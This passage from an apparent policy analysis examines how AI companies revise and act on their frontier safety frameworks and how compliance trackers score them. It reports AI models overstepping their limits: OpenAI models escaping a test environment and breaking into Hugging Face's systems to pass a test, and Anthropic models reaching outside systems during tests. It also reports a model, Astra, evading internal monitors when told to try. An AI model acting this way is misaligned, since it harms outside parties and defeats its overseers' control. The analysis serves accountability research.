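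These figures depend on fine judgments about wording. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round of coding, other runs and versions of Claude checked it, and Zhu settled the disputes. No second person coded the changes independently. The coders agreed well on whether a change was material, but less well on whether a company had announced it. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient figure fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting each whole section as one change gives a strict figure of 49% and a lenient figure of 20%.

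California's law already requires a company to justify a material change. In the European Union, companies that have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must send regulators each update within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed. Zhu thinks these rules require the wrong document. A justification explains why a company revised its framework, but someone who wants to hold the company to its promises needs a list of which commitments changed and whether each became stronger or weaker. Under the present rules, a company can write that it has adjusted its safeguard requirements without saying which ones. The strict rate of silence did not fall after California's law took effect. It was 60% for the three revisions completed before then and 67% for the five completed after, though that is too few revisions to show what the law did.

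Anyone can find an unannounced change by running two public versions of a document through a comparison program. But the program marks every edit, down to the commas, so somebody still has to work out which ones matter. It also needs both versions, and Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document. A marked-up copy from the company solves part of the problem. The one Anthropic published for a small revision in April 2026 showed all five material changes, two of which were unclear from the changelog and version history. Without such a record, an auditor who checks a company against its current text may find full compliance with the commitments that remain after the revisions.

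### Anthropic gives up its pause

The best-known promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as worded in 2023, was to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Zhu reproduces this wording beside the later versions. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced it with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision.

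A firmer commitment to pause remained in the passages on security. In version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic promised that if a model required a certain standard of protection against theft, the company would not train another model of similar or greater ability until it had met that standard. Two readers could easily agree that training the second model before the protections were in place would break this promise.

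Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. The nearest replacement applies only when Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In that case the company will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". To show a breach, a critic would have to show that Anthropic was clearly in the lead and still believed it was.

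Anthropic announced the main change and defended it at length. It said that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable", and that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher danger levels. It believes other risks require action by the whole industry, so the new version separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends for everyone. There is a reasonable case for this, because a promise that a company would abandon as soon as it became hard to keep does not constrain the company, and a more modest one that it keeps might reduce risk more. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's extensive published reasoning with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

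Stelling and colleagues report a worry among researchers that if each company ties its safeguards to what others do, one company's lower standard becomes the baseline for the rest, and safeguards weaken at all of them. Anthropic's policy had this problem before version 3.0. Version 2.2 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, on the ground that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. The exception came with a promise to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation.

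A second complaint is that Anthropic did not disclose many of the revision's other changes. Zhu counts 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were new. The company's account ran to about 14,000 words but did not disclose 58 of the changes by a strict measure, or 27 by a lenient one. It never mentioned dropping a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. The old policy also called for a full assessment of any model that was notably better at risky tasks, which in effect meant a fourfold increase in effective computing power. Anthropic announced a new schedule of risk reports every three to six months, but did not say that it had dropped the fourfold trigger. It has published marked-up copies of five of its eight revisions, including all four since version 3.0, but not of this one, which is the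 largest.

Anthropic removed its hardest promises before its models reached the higher danger levels, so nobody will find out whether it would have kept them. The old commitment to pause was specific enough, but it was too easy to rewrite because the company could withdraw it and face only some criticism.

### Whether deeper promises need stronger enforcement

Anthropic's reason for the change, that one company can't keep a demanding promise alone, is close to a claim Downs and colleagues made about treaties in 1996, that deeper agreements, meaning those that require more, usually need stronger enforcement. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) reported a test of that claim. Downs and two co-authors read the texts of 50 environmental agreements to which the United States was a party. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, ten provided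 for specific sanctions, fines or enforcement in domestic courts and agencies, and five were too ambiguous to classify. The team scored each agreement for depth and strength of enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

That relationship is strong, but it can be explained in more than one way. Downs takes it to show that states attach penalties to the agreements that demand most of them. However, the team measured depth by how far states' behaviour had changed since signing, not by how much change the text required, and Downs describes this measure as crude. If penalties make states change more, the correlation would appear even among agreements that all asked for the same amount. States that already meant to change may also be the ones willing to accept penalties, in which case enforcement might contribute very little.

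Chayes and Chayes (1993), of the managerial school, argue in *On compliance* that nobody can verify empirically how well states comply with their agreements in general. On this view, "states mostly comply" and "states break treaties when it suits them" are rival assumptions, not findings. The school attributes most breaches to ambiguity and lack of capacity, so it would clarify the text and help the struggling state instead of punishing it.

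Downs replies that ambiguity and incapacity are often chosen. Negotiators who can't agree may write a vague sentence so they can announce a deal, and a government's capacity to carry out a treaty depends partly on how much it decides to spend. This suggests telling the two views apart by what happens once somebody points out the vagueness. If it was accidental, the parties should be keen to clear it up and find that fairly easy, but it will persist if it covers a disagreement they never resolved.

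Oil tanker rules show that wording and enforcement can also depend on each other. From 1954 to 1978, an international limit on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little success. Then the rules changed to require separate ballast tanks, which inspectors can see in port. A tanker without the right certificate risked detention, which cost about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school treats this as a success for transparency, but Downs and colleagues reply that transparency worked because detention was expensive.

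If the managerial view is right, the wording of AI frameworks will become more exact as companies gain experience, and time and technical help will improve compliance without fines. If the enforcement view is right, companies will loosen their promises as those promises become more burdensome to keep, unless enforcement also grows.

The revisions so far look more like the second prediction. Zhu finds that companies have repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI that speeds up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It later removed the figure and the dates, and said it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI had limited how often a model may be dishonest in a standard test, but replaced that limit with a general statement about acceptable risk. But the 2026 revisions by Meta and Google DeepMind each strengthened more existing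 commitments than they weakened. A company may also drop a number because it was wrong, which the managerial school would expect when circumstances change quickly.

California can fine a company for breaking a framework that the company writes for itself, which gives the company a new reason to promise less. This problem is mostly absent from the treaties Downs studied. Companies show no sign yet of rushing to weaken their commitments. Weakenings made up 78% of the material changes to existing commitments before the law took effect and 72% afterwards, though the number of revisions is small and some of the companies had other reasons to revise.

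Lack of capacity explains weak wording better in some areas than in others. In risk governance, the best answers from across the industry would together score 75%, but the median company scores 20%. Banking and nuclear power have long used board risk committees and internal auditors, so Stelling and colleagues suggest that the know-how exists and AI companies have not adopted it. In risk analysis, the best answers would together score only 39%, possibly because nobody has yet developed adequate methods. The managerial remedy of research and technical help seems more useful in that area than a fine.

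## What companies did when their own risk thresholds were reached

In a frontier safety framework, a company promises to add certain safeguards or stop work if a model reaches a certain threshold of ability. Until then, the company can keep the promise without changing anything, so its compliance is no evidence that it would keep the promise when that required a sacrifice. The promise is tested when a model reaches the threshold, which has happened at both Anthropic and OpenAI since May 2025.

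### Four responses to a crossing

When a model reaches a company's risk threshold, the company can act as promised, reinterpret the threshold so that the model falls outside it, rewrite the threshold, or decline to say whether the model has reached it.

xAI reinterpreted a threshold and later rewrote it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the case, one of several found by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a standard honesty test. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. xAI later dropped the limit. Nobody could call the original wording vague, so more careful drafting would probably not have helped. xAI could decide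 for itself what the limit covered, and could delete it when it liked.

OpenAI's reinterpretation of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in February 2026 relied on a real ambiguity in the text. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that the company rated "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of its two danger levels. For that rating, the framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI replied to critics that this applied only if the model could also work alone for long periods, an ability it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in a table column that explains why such models are dangerous, but not as a condition in the next column, which lists the required safeguards. The critics' reading fits the text better, though OpenAI's isn't absurd. As Gallagher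 points out, no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release.

A company can also delay finding out whether it has reached a threshold by not running new tests. In its framework, Google promises an evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026, an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first pointed to the evaluations for the older model, and later said that Google had run additional ones.

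The threshold crossings that companies announce are unlikely to be representative of those that occur. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. But if other companies sometimes did, the public record would overrepresent crossings where compliance was manageable.

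### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time set out numbered standards of protection, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under the second. The third, ASL-3, is meant to stop people from using a model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is also meant to protect the model's weights from theft by capable criminal groups, though not by the best-resourced states.

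Anthropic's trigger for adopting a higher safety standard was unusually strict because uncertainty was enough to meet it. As summarized in *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must adopt the higher standard if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is far enough below it.

The evidence that Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger protections was inconclusive. According to a TIME article described in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, safety evaluators had found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic said only that it had not established whether the protections were needed, and that it might remove them if further tests showed they were not.

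Anthropic released the model with the protections in place. Separate programs called classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. Outsiders can earn rewards for finding ways around them. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights. For example, two people must approve access, and limits on outgoing traffic are meant to slow anyone trying to copy such large files. It reported a moderate increase in computing use and warned that the classifiers would sometimes block harmless requests.

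Anthropic appears to have acted as promised, but it described the step as a precaution that its policy allowed rather than required. Under the policy, the step was mandatory if the company couldn't show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. Otherwise, the step was voluntary and is weaker evidence about the rule.

The timing also doesn't show whether the company acted because of its own rule. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began the work when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require it, because it expected a later model to come closer to the threshold. A rule that a company takes seriously should lead it to start early, since it cannot install 100 security controls in the week before a launch. But a company that was simply worried about biological weapons would also have started early.

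### The July 2026 dispute over OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's higher danger level is called "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model meets the definition if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, important systems without human help. It also meets the definition if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI's policy is then to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level.

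Taken literally, that clause ends the halt once OpenAI has *specified* a standard, although other passages require the safeguards themselves to be in place during development. It also doesn't make clear whether "development" means work on one model or on every model of similar ability. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges from all the evidence whether a model has reached the level and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

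In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and the other was an unreleased prototype. For *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, Nolan (2026) asked several specialists whether the incident met the Critical definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought it did on a plain reading. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said it looked that way and asked whether OpenAI disputed it.

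Johnson also saw a possible defence, which was that the models had exploited unknown flaws but perhaps not flaws "of all severity levels". That defence applies only to the first half of the definition, because the second half doesn't include that phrase. The second half also seems closer to what happened, since the models had been set a test and worked out for themselves that attacking another company would help them pass it. OpenAI could still have argued that the methods weren't new or that the target wasn't well defended.

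OpenAI made neither argument. When Nolan asked whether the models had met the standard, a spokesperson replied that the company was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report. In its statement and updates on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it would take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group under the framework after the review. It also said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

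OpenAI later answered the question only in part. In August it said that earlier models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", had been assessed at High, but it didn't name the prototype. In September it described another model as the first that it was "designating" Critical. OpenAI had therefore evidently never rated the prototype Critical, but outsiders can't tell whether the advisory group examined the prototype and found it below the threshold, or never reached a decision because the company had already shelved it.

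On a narrow reading of the halt clause, OpenAI may have done everything a Critical rating would have required for the prototype, though it never conceded that the rating applied. The case is a poor test of the rule because a company would have good reason to lock away a model that had just broken into another firm, regardless of its framework.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

The next case began two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident and involved a different model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. It said it was tightening security around the model, monitoring all its work as an agent, and pausing any internal activity with Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements.

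OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave more detail. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other jobs involving Astra, though some that met the new requirements were continuing. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says the pause was the first time the company had halted parts of its AI development over safety.

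On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system, and had turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

Whether OpenAI acted as promised depends on how one reads the halt clause. It stopped only the development work that fell short of its new requirements. The company could reply that the clause no longer applied once it had written those requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) interprets the framework as requiring safeguards even for internal use, and reports that the company paused any work without them until it complied.

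From 7 August to 1 September, Astra was a model that *might* be Critical. OpenAI then announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly rated Astra Critical while lacking sufficient safeguards for it, which is the situation the halt clause was written for. The timing may only reflect how long careful testing takes. But OpenAI decided both when the model had crossed the threshold and when the safeguards were ready, so it could always make the two dates coincide.

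In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. A commentary from that time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the responses to the Critical level were "not yet specified". The update was still unfinished when the threshold was reached. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, and the September rating still used the 2025 definition. In November it published safeguards for research, internal use and public release, as the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. They include training models without an internet connection and a mechanism that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

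OpenAI thus acted on its threshold and began to rewrite it at the same time. It is hard to object to a rewrite when the old text requires the company to have a standard but doesn't include it. It would be more worrying if the new version raised the level at which the duties begin.

A company can call a safeguard sufficient even if it doesn't work perfectly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release reports that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and much harder to trick into helping with attacks. It also reports that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. Those monitors are among the protections OpenAI cites for the Critical level. OpenAI disclosed this weakness itself, but it also decided alone that the remaining risk was acceptable.

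### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that it had crossed a different kind of threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that models could improve faster than people can study and control them. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up.

Nobody can check this by testing a released model. An outsider can measure the time between public releases, but can't see unreleased models or tell how much of any speed-up comes from AI's help rather than from extra chips and staff. Readers have therefore depended on Anthropic's own risk reports.

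METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One piece of evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the company's models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how the company framed them. METR's earlier research had also found that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. The report's other main evidence came from internal tests of research ability and internal tracking of the pace of progress. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that these sources weren't public and that the report only summarised their results.

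In August Anthropic published another risk report, 186 pages long. In a November review, METR concluded that the report had understated how much research was accelerating.

By then METR had seen internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up too. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that the public can't check METR's estimate.

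Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The sequence suggests that monitoring mattered. After Anthropic described its own position, METR, an outsider with access, found the description too mild, and Anthropic then declared a crossing. If Anthropic didn't change the threshold between August and November, the case resembles a rise in monitoring under an unchanged rule. (A comparison starting in February would be much harder to interpret, because Anthropic published five new versions of its policy between February and July.) However, research was speeding up throughout, and Anthropic might have declared the crossing in November without METR. Anthropic also had a reason to be candid in a share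 filing that it didn't have in a voluntary report, because companies can face legal claims if they mislead investors.

METR's estimate concerns progress that had already happened, while Anthropic based its declaration partly on what it expected to happen. The threshold's wording allows either. This is a strength, because a company can act before the danger is visible, but it also lets a company declare the threshold met without saying whether its current models had already met it, and if so, since when. Less than a month has passed since the declaration, so it is too soon to judge what Anthropic will do differently because of it.

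### Whether they would have acted anyway

A company's adoption of a safeguard as its model crosses a threshold does not prove that the rule had force, because the company might have adopted the safeguard without it. For example, the Critical rating over the summer followed the break-in at Hugging Face so closely that it is hard to tell whether the rule or the break-in prompted OpenAI's safeguards.

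Suppose a company that takes its framework seriously has a 95% chance of pausing some training after such a summer, while a company that ignores its framework has a 70% chance, because it has just seen its models attack another firm. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4, so an observer who began at even odds should be only 58% confident that a company that paused takes its framework seriously. Without the incident, a company that ignores its framework might have a 10% chance of pausing, and the same pause would raise the observer's confidence to about 90%. These figures are invented, but they show how much a public scandal can reduce the value of good behaviour as evidence.

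OpenAI describes the two-week pause as a response to the July incident, and the universal monitoring of Astra as a response to the finding of 7 August. If that is right, the framework had more influence on the monitoring than on the pause. But the company also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so its statements don't establish what prompted each measure.

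Internal plans from before the threshold was crossed would be better evidence. If OpenAI had a draft standard for Critical models in the spring of 2026, with a budget and a date, the framework was probably shaping its work before the incident. What OpenAI has published suggests otherwise. The company describes defining stronger requirements in the weeks *after* the break-in, and admits that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Anthropic's recorded preparations for ASL-3 predate the model that needed them and closely follow the standard in its policy. But Anthropic wrote that policy, and may have written down what it already intended to do.

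How much a company gives up also helps show whether it changed its behavior. OpenAI's case doesn't fit the diagnosis of a rule that was already satisfied when the company adopted it, because OpenAI held back its largest training run and accepted spending a fifth more on computing for the work it monitors. In 2025 Anthropic described the extra computing for its new filters as moderate, without giving a figure, and mentioned no delay to Claude Opus 4. But a large sacrifice doesn't show why a company made it. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers without a pause. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and California has since sued it over the July incident. Any of these could make a pause worthwhile even for a company with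 no framework.

Rival companies are the nearest thing to a comparison group. In August 2026, OpenAI had a halt clause and paused some of its work. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own firm promise to pause, and on 14 August it said that no pause was needed if it followed the safeguards in its report. This is what one would expect if halt clauses affect what companies do.

The two companies being compared also differed in many other ways. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, but they did so because someone had mistakenly given them internet access, not because they had escaped. Anthropic also said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI to pause. Nobody outside the company has shown that its models were as good at hacking as Astra when it said this.

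OpenAI is a poor comparison for judging whether the ASL-3 rule caused Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI strengthened its own biological safeguards in June 2025, a month after Anthropic, but it was approaching a similar threshold in a similar framework. Their actions are equally consistent with both rules being effective and with both companies simply sharing a worry. xAI would be a more useful comparison because its framework consisted largely of placeholders until August 2025. The case for Anthropic's rule would be considerably stronger if an independent laboratory found that xAI's models from that summer had comparable biological abilities and that xAI had released them with much weaker protection. If xAI had protected them just as well, Anthropic's rule would probably deserve little of the credit for its safeguards.

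## What compliance trackers can and cannot show

Companies rarely announce that a model has crossed one of their thresholds, and many commitments have no threshold to cross. For those, outsiders depend mostly on compliance trackers, which are published scorecards that rate companies against their promises, usually based on public documents. The most detailed tracker for the 2023 White House commitments is the study by Wang and colleagues, which gave 16 companies an average score of 53%. The way the researchers awarded points doesn't support the conclusion that the companies keep about half of their promises.

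### From eight promises to 480 decisions

The White House text gives no test for whether a company has done enough. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven for each commitment, and tied every indicator to an excerpt from the text. For the promise to protect model weights, the three indicators are whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and limits access to people whose jobs require it. They scored each of the 16 companies 1 or 0 on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

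For each pair, the researchers searched the company's blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies up to 31 December 2024, both by hand and with an AI search tool. They used only what the company chose to publish, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A score of 1 means they found a document showing that the company had done what the excerpt calls for. A score of 0 means they found no document, or none that was good enough.

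Two of the researchers scored all the pairs separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the rest. Two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is weaker agreement than it looks. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Their separate scoring was in effect the two-reader test for vagueness, applied to the entire text.

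OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%). Apple came last with four (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average is 53% (256 points out of 480) in the longer version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, but 54% in the abstract of their conference version. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, instead of each indicator, the average is 49%.

### Acting and disclosing

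A company earns a point only if it does something and also tells the public about it. So, as long as nobody claims a practice that they don't have,

score = share of promised practices carried out × share of those that companies disclose

The 16 companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero. Very different situations would produce these scores.

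| Practices carried out | Share of those disclosed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 100% | 17% |
| 34% | 50% | 17% |
| 85% | 20% | 17% |
| 100% | 17% | 17% |

In the first row, most companies are ignoring their promise. In the third, most are keeping it, but four-fifths of the work is invisible. The 17% score is only a lower limit on what companies do, so the true figure could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. Low scores make the headlines, but they are the least informative about conduct. A score of 92% would leave only eight points of doubt. If some companies claim practices they don't have, the true figure could also be below the score.

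A company's silence about a practice is stronger evidence that it doesn't follow the practice if companies that do follow it usually say so. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks it 80% likely that a company guards its weights properly, and that a company that does so has a 20% chance of publishing the fact. If the observer then finds nothing, the probability falls only to 76%. If companies liked to advertise the practice, and the chance of publishing were 95%, the same silence would cut the probability from 80% to 17%. A scoring system that gives a 0 in both cases doesn't reflect this difference in the evidence.

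Security commitments are the hardest to judge this way. A detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief, so a careful company has a good reason not to publish one. Outsiders can test a bug bounty (a reward for people who report faults) by reporting a bug, and they can check for a watermark by generating a picture, but they have no similar way to test the security of a company's servers.

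A company may also have little to protect. Meta and Stability AI were publishing the weights of their main models at the time, so the promise covered only the weights they held back. Palantir, as far as the researchers knew, didn't develop frontier models at all, and their paper scores it inconsistently. The introduction lists Palantir among the 11 companies with zero points, which puts the average score at 17% (8 of 48 points). The appendix gives Palantir all three points by default, which makes it the highest scorer and raises the average to 23% (11 of 48). Without Palantir, the average is 18%.

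Secrecy isn't a complete excuse, however. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft both described a secure research environment with access controls. Wang and colleagues infer that the silent companies could say more without putting their weights at risk. That seems right, but it is a criticism of their disclosure, and their actual security could be good or bad. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), another tracker, does not assess investment in weight security because companies so rarely publish anything about it.

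### Points for nothing new

High scores are more trustworthy as a description of conduct, but they don't show that a promise changed it. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do. Wang and colleagues say that market forces clearly encourage this, and it is hard to see how a company could sell a model without telling customers what it is for. If 15 of the 16 would have done so anyway, the promise changed the conduct of one company, an effect of about six percentage points, although the score is 100%.

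Sharing non-public information with the government scored only 12.5%, because only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point. Both did so through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The government set up that institute after the first companies had signed, so neither company can have had such an agreement in July 2023. The lower score may therefore represent more change than the perfect one. But the promise may not have caused that change, because the institute might have obtained the agreements without it.

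Some companies earned points for things they had done long before signing or were legally required to do. Salesforce got its point for protecting children by belonging to a task force on child abuse material, but the source dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed. Anthropic got the same point for reporting such material to a national clearing house, which US law already required online services to do once they knew of it. Meta earned the point through partnerships with two child-protection organisations, even though, as the researchers note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The researchers chose to credit any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct contradicted it. It is difficult to think of a better rule for a commitment that mentions only "protecting children".

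All 16 companies also earned a point for joining a forum on AI safety, because they belonged to a consortium run by the same government institute. The researchers found no evidence that companies gave the government any non-public information there.

The commitment on watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images scored highest, at 92%. But eight of the 16 companies don't make models that produce sound or images, and each received all four points by default. Those 32 points and Palantir's three for security make up about one in seven of all the points in the study. Leaving out these company-commitment pairs lowers the overall average from 53% to about 50%. The eight companies that do make such models still averaged 84% on watermarks, so the high score isn't due only to the default points.

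A yes-or-no indicator also doesn't show whether a practice is thorough or weak. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, quotes the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman on bug bounties. Google, Microsoft and Meta technically kept their promise to offer them, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models altogether. Less than six months later, Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft and OpenAI full marks for this commitment. OpenAI may have widened its programme in between, or the two assessments may have applied different standards.

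Transformer also cites a Washington Post story that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI has three points out of three for red-teaming, and the story could not have lowered that score because of the study's rule against using press reports.

### What a claim of effect would need

Wang and colleagues describe companies' scores at the end of 2024 and don't claim that the commitments caused them. To estimate an effect, a researcher would also need scores from before the companies signed and scores for companies that never did. Suppose signatories had gone from 40% to 53% while similar companies that didn't sign went from 30% to 41%. The difference-in-differences estimate would be 13 minus 11, or two percentage points.

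Good comparison companies are scarce because most of the leading American developers signed. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI didn't, but the first two are foreign and xAI was founded in the same year as the commitments.

Comparing early signatories with later ones doesn't solve the problem. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Signing two months earlier can hardly explain a 24-point gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what the commitments require. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum also averaged higher than the other ten companies, at 74% compared with 41%. The forum publishes guidance on keeping such commitments, so membership might help, but its founders were also the companies most interested in safety rules to begin with.

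Knowing when companies adopted each practice would be useful even without a comparison group. The researchers' automated search covered what a company had done "since the beginning of 2023", about six months before anybody signed and 18 months before Apple did, so a company could earn a point for a practice it adopted in the spring of 2023. The team has released its reasons and sources for all 480 pairs, so somebody could find out when each practice began and discard those that began before the company signed. The remaining practices would give a rough upper limit on how much new conduct the promises had produced, at least among the practices that companies disclose.

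Even a perfect before-and-after comparison of these scores could mislead, because signing a promise gives a company a reason to disclose more of what it does. Suppose companies carried out 80% of the promised practices both before and after signing, but disclosed half of those before and two-thirds after. The score would rise from 40% to 53% with no change in conduct. Something like this may have happened in places. Anthropic, for instance, now has a web page listing its commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues rightly recommend the page as a model for other companies, but a company that builds one will look more compliant than an equally diligent company that doesn't.

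They also suggest that governments ask companies to report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did about each commitment. This would partly be to clarify whether the companies had done anything they would not have done anyway. Companies will try to make themselves look good in these reports, but an auditor could check a claim about when a programme began against budgets and job advertisements.

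### Trackers of published frameworks

The disclosure problem does not arise when companies promise to publish something. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. A company that had an excellent framework but kept it secret would still have broken the commitment, so failure to publish one is evidence of noncompliance.

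METR keeps the simplest record, a count of existing frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies as of December 2025. Ten of them are among the 16 that signed at Seoul. The six signatories not on the list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. In June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai.

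This looks like an unenforced rule in the strict sense. A framework is easy to write, so even a small penalty would probably have led to one, though it might not have been good.

METR also records which of nine common elements each framework contains. All twelve say something about accountability, nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR's count shows what the documents mention, not how well they deal with it. Stelling and colleagues, who graded the same twelve companies' frameworks for quality, gave a median score of 18%. The count also goes out of date quickly. METR included Anthropic among the eight based on version 2.2 of its policy, but Anthropic dropped that version's firm promise two months later.

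The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group behind the Seoul Commitment Tracker, graded companies on the quality of their frameworks as well as on whether they had published them. It announced the results nine days after the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the 16 companies, including Meta, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, although Meta had published a framework by then. The group found the risk thresholds vague at every company. Its verdict therefore depends on how much detail the Seoul text requires, and a reader who takes that text more literally could pass some companies that the group failed.

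### A report card that looks at conduct

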